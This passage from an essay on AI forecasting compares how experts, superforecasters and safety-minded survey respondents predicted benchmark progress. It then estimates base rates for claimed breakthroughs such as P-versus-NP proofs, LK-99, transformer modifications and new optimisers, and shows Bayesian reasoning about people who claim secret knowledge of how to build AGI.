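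In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who also works on AI safety, paid the forecasting company Hypermind to collect predictions of how AI would score on several tests, including MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. The first predictions could be checked within a year, and he reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the real scores were far above what the forecasters thought likely. He and the experts he talked to had also expected less progress.

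Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for the following year. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), he and the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave the best-calibrated predictions, meaning their probabilities fitted the results best. Hypermind's superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and they did so again in the second year, when machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved. This is a good result for one safety researcher, but the Metaculus crowd, which anyone can join, did about as well.

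The largest comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 experts and superforecasters went through four stages of forecasting and debate. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

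By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. On AI, the tournament's participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
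| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Everyone underestimated AI, but the experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four questions are not independent, because AI improving faster than people expected would push up all four results together. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, therefore overstates their advantage. Most of the evidence comes from the first result, just as a second medical test adds little if it reacts to the same substance in your blood as the first. The experts' advantage is probably worth a ratio nearer 4 than 65.

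The published scores show this advantage for AI experts as a group and don't separate out those who work on safety. The advantage also disappeared when all subjects were combined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

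Individual experts and superforecasters did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat the simple methods of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate in the short run were more worried about the long run, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The tournament therefore doesn't show that either the worried or the calm are better forecasters. But its 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and green energy as well as AI, so the more worried participants could still have done better on the AI questions alone.

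### A survey of worried forecasters

The closest thing to a test of the safety community's forecasting is an online survey that the AI Digest ran for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed the answers of 421 people. Most had found the survey through the Digest's newsletter or posts on X. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI calls this combination of views fairly common in the AI safety community.

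| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
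| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five tests and reasonably close on two more. On the fifth, Cybench, it was 20 points too low. Some respondents had thought companies would avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores because these would attract scrutiny.

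They did much worse on revenue, which they underestimated even though they were more excited about AI than almost anyone. The starting figure they saw was partly out of date, and Epoch AI estimates that it should have been about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew nearly fivefold.

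Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for an increase in the cybersecurity rating, 65% for the ability to act independently, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The median forecasts had a total surprise of 3.1 bits (lower is better), about the same as the 3 bits from answering 50% to every question. This was the subject closest to the respondents' main concern, but three questions are too few to conclude much.

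In the survey, the half who expected such machines by 2030 scored slightly lower than those with longer timelines, but the difference could easily be chance. People who believe in short timelines may therefore be no better at predicting the next year of AI progress. Epoch AI explains that short-term predictions and timelines need not match, because someone may expect test scores to rise quickly but think the tests have little to do with replacing human workers.

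The survey shows that people with these views can predict test scores fairly well a year ahead. It had no comparison group of sceptics or ordinary engineers, so it can't show whether they predict better than others.

### How the sceptics did

Critics who count safety researchers' wrong predictions should count their own too. The reader who returned to Taylor's 2019 essay and admitted having been "way too bearish" about AI also said that the people promoting AI in 2019 were right that most of the public underrated it. In the reader's view, some of them made bad arguments, and perhaps they should not have talked about "AGI", but anyone who had simply believed them would have been closer to the truth.

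Experts with more moderate views have also been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, people from industry and others. In late 2025 it asked how well AI would do on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the panel's median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

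A reader of that report pointed out that this jump was smaller than it looks. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 raised that total by two. The experts were still wrong, but on a test this small each problem changes the score by almost 7 percentage points.

The panel also forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures task length in hours of skilled human work and finds the longest tasks a model can complete with an 80% success rate. The figure was 1.5 hours when the panel answered in spring 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters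 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed. The model reached 3.1 hours, close to the year-end forecasts, with more than seven months left in the year.

The same panel thought it 80% likely that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute counts an AI system as AGI only if it outperforms a worker at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey expected something even more difficult about twenty years sooner. Nobody can score either group on this yet. The panel's low forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro is only weak evidence that its date for AGI is too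 late, because a model can do well on every test and still be bad at most jobs.

The superforecasters may be learning. They were the most cautious group in 2022, but in 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at the same 80% success rate by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

### Right for the wrong reasons

Someone can be right about the direction of AI and wrong about how it will get there. A person who said in 2008 that AI would become extremely important within a generation was right and deserves credit, since most people were not paying attention. But if the same person expected a small team to achieve this in a basement with a few insights and cheap computers, the correct prediction doesn't support their belief about insights, which is what matters for the claim that someone knows how to build AGI.

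For example, one commenter on the bet, who had won silver at the Olympiad as a student and later served on the jury of a similar contest, argued in detail that an AI could win gold fairly soon. He thought specialised programs for solving systems of equations could already handle most of the geometry, and that similar tricks would cover many other problems. If the problems were easy that year, he thought, such a machine could win without being very intelligent. Google and OpenAI did win gold, but with language models, so his prediction was roughly right but his reasons turned out not to matter much.

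Christiano had said in advance that the bet tested little more than an intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky liked similar methods for proving theorems by computer, so a gold medal would be weak evidence about which of them understood intelligence better.

Yudkowsky came close to claiming such an understanding in his conversation with Ngo. He said he had "specific ideas" about how to get AGI that went beyond making networks bigger, and these led him to reject estimates of AGI's computing needs based on the size of the human brain. He argued that brains and computers both use energy, but in such different ways that you could never work out one's consumption from the other's. He thought anyone who knew how an AGI would really use its computing power would likewise give up the comparison with brains.

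Ngo answered that learning more had sometimes moved him the other way. He had once been persuaded by the argument that AI would leap ahead just as humans had leapt ahead of chimpanzees. After studying how the human leap happened, he attributed part of it to a sudden growth of culture, which would not happen again in AI training.

Yudkowsky didn't explain his ideas about how to build AGI. He said that if such a theory is true, it is "a disservice to Earth to speak it", and if it is false, an argument that relies on it fails. That may be a good reason to keep a theory secret, but people can still test a secret theory if its holder uses it to make predictions that others would not make. Yudkowsky said that his view mostly doesn't produce such predictions for the years before AGI.

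Even a run of bold, correct predictions can be luck if enough people are trying. Imagine 1,000 people who write about AI but have no special knowledge, each making five unrelated predictions that each have a 10% chance of coming true. The chance that a given person gets at least three right is about 0.9%, so you should expect about nine people to do so. Journalists would interview those nine and ignore the other 991.

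Contests that fix the questions beforehand and score everyone avoid much of this problem. Ajeya Cotra, who has studied AI timelines for years, came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest's survey, and the well-known forecaster Peter Wildeford came fourteenth. These results are better evidence of skill than a prediction found afterwards, because both people were prominent before the results came in. But one high place could be luck, and a second on next year's questions would be much more convincing.

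## How often do claimed breakthroughs turn out to be real?

The sceptic who put the chance of a real AGI secret at about zero was arguing from a base rate but gave no figures. To calculate one, you would need a list of everyone who has claimed to know how to build AGI and how each claim turned out. No complete list exists, so you have to estimate the rate from claims that are similar in some way. The estimate depends heavily on which kind of claim you use, because some kinds have apparently never succeeded, while others hold up more than a quarter of the time.

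### Proofs about P and NP

A famous question in computer science is whether P equals NP. Roughly, P is the set of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the set of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For example, a computer can easily check that a salesman's route visits every city and is shorter than 1,000 miles, but finding such a route may mean trying an enormous number of routes. If P equals NP, there is also a quick way to find one. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a correct answer.

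Gerhard Woeginger, a computer scientist, collected papers that try to settle whether P equals NP on *The P-versus-NP page*. The page had 116 numbered entries when he last revised it in September 2016. According to Woeginger, only one of these papers had passed peer review, survived thorough checking by experts and won general acceptance. That paper, by Mihalis Yannakakis, showed that one way of trying to prove P equals NP could never work, so it didn't settle the question. That leaves 0 successful claims out of about 116. The total is approximate because a few entries don't claim a full proof and others cover several papers.

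Many of the proofs must be wrong, because at least 37 entries claim that P equals NP and at least 32 claim that it doesn't. In 2012 one contributor announced a proof that they differ, in 2015 a proof that they are equal, and in 2016 another proof that they differ. Some of these papers appeared in journals that describe themselves as peer-reviewed, so publication alone was weak evidence that a proof was correct.

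Experts have examined only some of the entries. In *debunking proofs* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, a researcher explained that most people in the field don't think checking claimed proofs is worth their time, and that he no longer even visits websites that claim to have one. Lipton disagreed in a 2014 piece, *in praise of pnp proofs*, saying that he and a colleague had spent a good deal of time on such papers and thought there were reasons to look at them.

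Aaronson's *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* offers a quick test. He advises readers to ignore the author's credentials, because judging by them has led to catastrophic mistakes in the history of mathematics. He asks whether the argument would also "prove" that a similar problem is hard when computers can already solve it quickly. If it would, the argument must contain a mistake. Aaronson was pretty sure that this test had refuted every attempt he had seen. But applying it requires the manuscript, which someone keeping their method secret doesn't share.

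A record of 0 in 116 doesn't mean that the next claim has no chance. If each claim independently had a probability p of being right, then

probability that all 116 fail = (1 − p)^116

If p = 1%, the chance of seeing no successes is about 31%, so the record is compatible with a success rate of 1 in 100. It is hard to reconcile only with rates of about 1 in 40 or more. The record was also bound to contain only failures while the question remained unanswered. A similar list for Fermat's Last Theorem would have contained only failures for more than three centuries, and then one success when Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s.

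Claims to know how to build AGI are about as ambitious as these claimed proofs. The comparison is relevant to professionals such as safety researchers, since Woeginger's list includes university staff as well as an undergraduate. It may be too pessimistic, because several quite different designs might lead to AGI, which would make it easier to find one that works. But unlike a correct proof, which is finished once someone has written it down, a correct idea for AGI may still leave most of the work to do.

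### A superconductor that failed in four weeks

Physicists can test some grand claims much faster. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but the known ones work only when they are very cold or under enormous pressure. In July 2023 a Korean team led by Lee Sukbae and Kim Ji-Hoon claimed that a compound called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. They published a recipe with common ingredients, and laboratories around the world started making samples within days. By mid-August most experts had concluded that LK-99 was not a superconductor. Copper sulphide, an impurity in the samples, explained the sudden drop in resistance that had impressed the team.

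The Korean researchers had begun studying the material in 1999. Their small group held the idea for 24 years, and other people disproved it about four weeks after they could first test it. This matters for claims about AGI because it suggests that researchers can work sincerely and in private for years and still be wrong.

Tests take longer when an experiment is hard to repeat. In October 2020 Ranga Dias's laboratory at the University of Rochester reported in *Nature* a superconductor that worked at 15 °C and more than two million times atmospheric pressure. Critics objected to how the laboratory had analysed its data, and *Nature* retracted the paper in September 2022. These two failures were chosen because they are famous, so they don't show how often claimed breakthroughs in physics turn out to be real.

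### Retests of machine-learning improvements

Claims in machine learning are closer to the subject of AGI, and several groups have retested many of them at once. By 2021 researchers had proposed many changes to the transformer, usually with results that seemed to show an improvement, but hardly anyone used most of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tried to find out why by rebuilding dozens of these changes in the same software and training the resulting models with mostly the same settings.

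Their results cover 51 variants, counting slight changes to the same idea separately. At the end of training, 15 predicted text better than the ordinary transformer, some by tiny amounts. Five of the 15 were versions of the gated linear unit, in which one signal inside a layer controls how much of another gets through. Most of the others had more parameters, ran more slowly or had been invented in the software the team was using.

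A retest can also fail because the people doing it make mistakes. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the new versions. The six who replied all confirmed that the versions were correct. The team also tried 25 different settings for one disappointing method, the Universal Transformer. They improved it but never got it to match the ordinary transformer.

This work is now old and used small models. Zhao, Lu and colleagues asked the same question about 19 newer changes in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), using models with 1.2 billion parameters. They scored each model on twelve tests of ability. Six changes improved on the ordinary model by clearly more than two training runs usually differ. But if you test 19 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, you should expect about one to pass. Only two improvements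 remained after a strict correction for this.

One of the two then failed to train properly in a model with 3 billion parameters. The other, Softpick, was the only one of the 19 to pass every check. It had raised the average test score from 48.3% to 49.2%.

Zhao and colleagues did not adjust the training settings to suit each method, so some of the failures might have done better with different settings. They also picked the 19 changes to cover different parts of the transformer, so the success rate for all published changes could be higher or lower. Five changes made the model significantly worse. One of these, sigmoid attention, raised the model's prediction error by only 2.4% but lowered its test scores by 16 points, so it might have seemed nearly harmless to someone who checked only prediction error.

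### Claimed and measured speedups

In training, the optimiser is the rule that decides how much to change each of a network's parameters at every step. Most companies have used one called AdamW. Inventors of new optimisers have usually claimed that theirs train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast, and in one case 3 times. A speedup of 2 means that AdamW would need twice as much text to reach the same prediction error:

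speedup = text AdamW needs / text the new optimiser needs

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these optimisers with AdamW after carefully tuning the settings for each. The best ones were faster, but by much less than most inventors had claimed, and the advantage shrank as the models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best optimisers no longer improved the average score on ordinary tests of ability. Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon, one of the best new optimisers, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

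Much of the exaggeration came from weak comparisons. Many inventors had tested their optimisers against AdamW with settings borrowed from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate and made AdamW about twice as fast on a small model. An inventor who compared a well-tuned new method with AdamW at the original learning rate could therefore honestly report a twofold speedup, even if the new method was no better than a well-tuned AdamW.

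Other researchers have since challenged the part about larger models. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady speedup of about 1.4 times for Muon and two similar optimisers when their settings are adjusted correctly for model size.

| Model size (parameters) | Usual claim | Wen and colleagues | *Hyperparameter Transfer* |
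|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 1.4 to 2 | at most 1.4 | about 1.4 (from 190 million) |
| 300 to 520 million | 1.4 to 2 | about 1.3 | about 1.4 |
| 1.2 billion | 1.4 to 2 | about 1.1 | about 1.4 (up to 1.4 billion) |

*Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) gives somewhat higher figures for most training lengths, 1.4 to 1.7 for Muon and 1.3 to 1.7 for another optimiser, SOAP. The Chinese company Moonshot also trained its large Kimi K2 model with a version of Muon. So the best new optimisers are probably better than AdamW, though usually by less than the claimed factor of two. SOAP's inventors had claimed only 1.4 and were among the few who had tuned AdamW properly before comparing.

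These retests are useful because the original claims came from ordinary, honest researchers who published the details and still often got the size of the effect wrong. Someone who can't show anyone the details would probably make at least as many mistakes. But these claims are much smaller than a claim to know how to build AGI, so their success rate is probably too high an estimate for AGI claims.

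### Claims to have AGI or its missing piece

The best reference class would be earlier claims about AGI itself, but they are hard to count or score. One is the Singularity Institute's unpublished theory of 2003, which led to nothing that outsiders have seen. In March 2023 Microsoft researchers argued that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete version of AGI. Whether it does depends on the definition, but GPT-4 could not do most of the intellectual work that people do. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood. He didn't describe a method, so nobody outside the company could test the claim. Some claims that AI companies made in 2026 have the same problem.

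The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a better case because its inventors published it. Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, released the paper in June 2025, and posts about it on X soon had more than four million views. HRM has only 27 million parameters. It has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, imitating how the brain is thought to work on several timescales. Sapient reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Many people took this as a sign that a small, brain-like design could reason in ways much larger models could not.

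*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports tests of the model by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles. HRM scored 32% on a hidden set of puzzles, which was lower than 41% but still impressive for such a small model. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored 2%. The testers then changed one part at a time to find out where the performance came from.

The testers first replaced the brain-like design with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else. Even without tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. Most of the gain came from an outer loop, covered only briefly in the paper, that feeds the model's answer back in for improvement. A single round of improvement raised the score by 13 points. When the testers trained HRM only on the example pairs from the puzzles it would be tested on, it still scored 31% on the public set,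 compared with 41% before. Most of what HRM learned was therefore specific to those puzzles.

Later work fits this explanation. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has one network instead of two and only about 7 million parameters. ARC Prize reports scores of about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, both higher than HRM's. But in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) noted that it was unclear how much of this success came from the new design and how much from extra computing during the test or features specific to the puzzles.

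So HRM's inventors had a largely real result but were largely wrong about why it worked. This could easily happen to someone with a secret insight into AGI. They might have seen a system improve and believed they knew why, without an outsider ever swapping out its parts to check.

### Ideas that changed a lot

Some breakthroughs are real, and a fair base rate has to include them. The largest count comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), in which AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends, such as the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the power of explosives. The group measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate. If a quantity that had been growing by 2 units a year rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress in 5, so the jump would be worth 95 years.

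Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one jump equal to a century or more of progress at the earlier rate. In 12 of them, or 32% of all the trends, the earlier trend was also clear enough for the researchers to be confident that the jump was real. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) traced these clear cases to ten events. Nuclear weapons, for example, equalled about 7,000 years of earlier progress in the energy released per unit of weight.

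Unlike the claims about LK-99, the discovery of high-temperature superconductors held up. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller at IBM discovered a ceramic that became a superconductor at about 35 degrees above absolute zero. The next year other researchers reached 93 degrees with a related material. Someone who had dismissed every surprising claim about superconductors would have been wrong about one of the most important discoveries in the field.

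The 32% figure is too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *a prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate count of 12 "big" jumps in 50 technologies, and its author guessed that perhaps a third of these, or 4 in 50, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. Both figures also cover long periods of history. For a single new achievement, a better figure is 1.4%, the average share of new data points in AI Impacts' trends that were large, clear jumps.

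A jump also doesn't have to come from a secret idea. The Eiffel Tower was a huge jump in height, but other engineers could see how it worked. Nuclear weapons were secret, but building them took an enormous government project. An idea can also change a field without producing a measurable jump. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years when AlexNet won the 2012 image-recognition contest, although it had only two earlier years of results to compare it with. It also found none in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018.

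*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about AI. To find out which ideas had let companies train better language models with the same amount of computing, the researchers removed common improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of 2.

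Two changes were much more important. One was the switch from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the transformer. The other was a correction to Kaplan's scaling laws, which had led people to train models that were too large on too little text. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that with the computing available in 2023, all the improvements they could account for multiplied efficiency by 3,360. The transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the correction a factor of 3.7. Because the factors multiply, you have to compare their logarithms to find the share that came from these two:

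log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 88%

Everything else combined contributed a factor of only about 2.6. These numbers are quite uncertain, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the researchers had to extrapolate very far to reach the scale of 2023. Still, they support the view that a single idea can be worth far more than many small improvements.

They give less support to the claim that a small group might be keeping such an idea secret, because the transformer's advantage grew with computing power. It was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM on the smaller training runs, and the factor of 352 appears only at a scale that few organisations can afford. A nonprofit that had invented the transformer privately would probably have had no way of finding out how good it was.

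### Forgotten failures and untested secrets

People forget claimed breakthroughs that failed, just as they forget safety papers that had no effect on capabilities, and this can greatly inflate the apparent success rate. In a hypothetical case, researchers announce 200 breakthroughs and 4 are real. Twenty years later, people remember all 4 but only about 20 of the 196 failures. The real success rate is 2%, but it is about 17% among the claims people remember. Woeginger's list is valuable because he recorded the failures as they happened, which nobody has done for AGI.

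All the success rates here come from claims that someone was able to test, so they leave out secret ones. If the Korean team had kept its recipe private, LK-99 might still be a promising idea that a few people had heard about. Secret claims could in principle succeed more often than published ones, but that would be surprising, because people with bad ideas also have reasons for secrecy, and secret ideas get less criticism.

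As a rough starting estimate, a capable researcher's new idea has a 0.14% chance, or about 1 in 700, of taking someone most of the way to AGI. This is the product of two numbers. The first is AI Impacts' 1.4%, used here as the chance that the idea is a very large advance, which is probably generous. The second is a guess that 1 in 10 very large advances would take someone most of the way to AGI. This fraction should be small, since the transformer was a very large advance and did not do so. Someone could reasonably defend an estimate several times higher or ten times lower, and evidence about a particular researcher can then raise or lower it.

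| Reference class | How many held up | Who checked | How well it fits a claim to know how to build AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed answers to P versus NP | 0 of about 116 | Experts, for some entries | Equally ambitious, but there may be more than one way to build AGI |
| Two room-temperature superconductors | 0 of 2, both chosen because they were famous | Other laboratories and critics | Similar in ambition, but far too few cases for a rate |
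| Changes to the transformer, retested in 2021 | 15 of 51, some only barely | Narang and colleagues | Right field, but much smaller claims |
| Changes to the transformer, retested in 2026 | 2 of 19, and 1 after a test on a larger model | Zhao and colleagues | Right field, but much smaller claims |
| New optimisers | The best gave real gains, usually smaller than claimed | Wen and colleagues, with later groups partly disagreeing | Useful for judging exaggeration |
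| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Most of the score, but not the explanation | ARC Prize | Close in subject, but a single case |
| Sudden jumps in technology | 12 of 38 trends, or 1.4% of new data points | AI Impacts | Covers real advances, not claims, and the trends were likely to contain jumps |
| Ideas that made language models more efficient | 2 produced 88% of the estimated gain | Gundlach and colleagues | Right field, but includes only ideas that had already succeeded |

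## How should a base rate be combined with evidence about one claimant?

A base rate is the starting estimate for a new claimant, and evidence about that person can then raise or lower it. In the medical example, a positive result on one good test raised the chance of illness from 0.1% to about 2%. The same arithmetic works for someone who claims to know how to build AGI, but people disagree about almost every number that goes into it.

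### The sceptic's argument in steps

The sceptic in the 2022 LessWrong discussion had nothing against funding Yudkowsky's private work, but thought people shouldn't make plans around a researcher's secret without a particular reason to believe that the researcher has it and that it matters. The argument for giving any one researcher's secrets "~0 chance" of producing AGI has four steps:

1. Many people in AI say they have important secrets about it.
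2. At most a few of them know enough to produce AGI.
3. Outsiders have no evidence that separates this researcher from the others.
4. So outsiders should give this researcher about the same small chance as the others.

The sceptic never counted the claimants, so step 1 is an impression. Step 3 is more careful than it looks. The sceptic agreed that many claimants have achieved somewhat impressive things in AI, but if most of them have, those achievements won't help identify the one who is right.

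A little mathematics shows how small the chance in step 4 has to be. Suppose N people make such claims and at most k of the claims can be true. If you add up the probabilities you give to all the claims, you get the number of true claims you expect, which can't be more than k:

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N ≤ k

Dividing by N gives

average probability ≤ k / N

If 50 people each say they hold the only winning ticket in a lottery, at most one is right, so your probabilities for them can't average more than 2%. You can still give one person 90% if you have seen her ticket, but then the probabilities for the other 49 can't add up to more than 10%. The average should be below 2% if the winner might be someone outside the 50.

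The limit is useful only if the claims exclude one another. Several different designs might lead to AGI, and hundreds of people at one company might know the same design. If Altman was right in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, many people could truthfully have made the claim at once. Counting methods instead of people partly fixes this. If 2,000 claimants have 300 different methods and at most 2 work, the average probability that a method works is at most 0.67%.

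The limit also fails for partial insights. If AGI requires fifty ideas and fifty people have one each, all fifty are right to say they know something important about it. Here k equals N, so the formula allows an average of 100%. Taylor says Yudkowsky and Soares used to think they had some of the relevant insights, which is a weaker claim of this kind. The sceptic's argument therefore works against people who say they could build AGI, but has little force against people who say they have one piece of it.

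Someone who really has a dangerous secret may also tell nobody. In that case, people who announce secrets would be less likely to be right than people who have ideas in general.

### A worked example

Suppose 2,000 people say they know how to build AGI, and 2 of them are right. All the numbers in this example are invented. If you know nothing else about one of these people, your prior that this person is right should be 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999.

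You then learn that she has done impressive public work. Suppose 80% of the claimants who are right have done work like hers, and 4% of those who are wrong. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the odds rise to 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%. On average, you would still have to investigate about fifty people with records like hers to find one who could build AGI.

Next she gives an independent demonstration, in which people with no stake in the result confirm that her system does something no known method can do. Suppose 80% of the true claimants could pass this test, and 0.4% of the false ones. That is a ratio of 200:

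1/999 × 20 × 200 = 4,000/999

The probability that she is right is now only about 80%, even though the test wrongly passes just 1 false claimant in 250, because there were so many false claimants to begin with.

Suppose instead that you know nothing about her work, and she refuses to explain her idea because it is dangerous. If 90% of true claimants and 60% of false ones would refuse, the ratio is 1.5, and her refusal raises the chance that she is right from 0.1% to 0.15%. You would need about 17 independent pieces of evidence this weak to get from 0.1% to an even chance.

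The answers depend a lot on the prior:

| Prior | After a refusal to explain, alone | After impressive public work | After public work and the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.015% | 0.2% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 2% | 80% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 17% | 98% |

If the only evidence is a refusal, the choice of prior hardly matters, because her claim is unlikely to be true under every prior in the table. The choice matters much more once she has done good public work, because the probability then ranges from 0.2% to 17% depending on the prior. A 17% chance might be enough for a government to send someone to talk to her, but 0.2% probably isn't. As a rule of thumb, her claim reaches an even chance when the product of the likelihood ratios is about one divided by the prior, which is 100 for the most generous prior here and 10,000 for the least.

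Two people can also assign the demonstration the same ratio of 200 while their priors differ by a factor of 100. Before they argue about whether she is right, they should find out whether they disagree about the evidence or only about the prior.

You can multiply the two ratios only if 0.4% is the share of false claimants *who have also done impressive public work* that would pass the test. Those people are very able, and some of them might pass through ordinary good engineering. If 10% of them could, the ratio for the demonstration falls from 200 to 8, and her chance after it is only about 14%. Using a pass rate for the wrong group is probably the easiest way to fool yourself with a calculation like this, because each number can look reasonable on its own.

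### Choosing what to compare her with

How strongly the claimant's public work supports her claim depends on whom you compare her with, and so does her prior. Her work had a likelihood ratio of 20 here because the comparison was between true claimants and everybody who makes the claim, including people who have never trained a model. In an earlier example, a well-known improvement to AI had a ratio of only about 1.1 as evidence that a group knew how to build AGI, because that comparison was between equally able researchers.

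Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *By what metric do you judge a reference class*, a forum post, gives the example of Josh, who likes jazz, was born in Germany and has a freckle on his toe. Each fact puts him in a different group, and the rate you are looking for may differ between the groups. The post says you can almost always choose a group that gives the result you want, and offers $100 to anyone who solves the problem before 2022.

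Frequentists have to pick a class because they define a probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the problem also affects people who think of probability as a physical tendency, as the logical support that evidence gives to a claim, or as a reasonable degree of belief. Many philosophers had thought that it affected only frequentists. Some theories do avoid it, but Hájek thought they manage this by giving almost no guidance about what probability to assign. For example, if a probability is whatever you happen to believe, provided your beliefs are consistent, you never have to choose a class, but you also have no reason to prefer 0.1% to 90%.

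Hájek's solution was to treat every probability as conditional. In his view, there is a probability that our claimant is right given that she is a claimant, and a probability given that she is a claimant with a certain record, but no single probability that she is right. The two can differ without contradicting each other. He conceded that this doesn't tell you which one to use when you have to make a decision.

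Statisticians can do better when they have many cases. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, distinguish finding one person's probability from making predictions about many people at once. They argue that with many people, purely statistical methods can keep the reference class problem small, though they still can't solve it for one individual. For instance, an insurer with a million customers can check whether its predictions came true for smokers, for people over sixty and for smokers over sixty, and correct any that didn't. Nobody can do this for people who claim to know how to build AGI, because there are few of them and no claim has yet come true.

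Suppose the claimant is a respected scientist with an unusual theory of intelligence. A hostile critic might group her with cranks. None of the about 116 entries on Woeginger's list settled whether P equals NP, so the critic might give her 1 chance in 10,000. A more neutral person might group her with accomplished scientists who have new ideas, for whom the earlier rough estimate was 1 in 700, or 0.14%.

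Her admirers would probably compare her to the early believers in deep learning. In the 1990s and 2000s, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and a few others kept working on neural networks while most AI researchers preferred other methods, and turned out to be right. If she is like them, her chance of being right might seem better than even.

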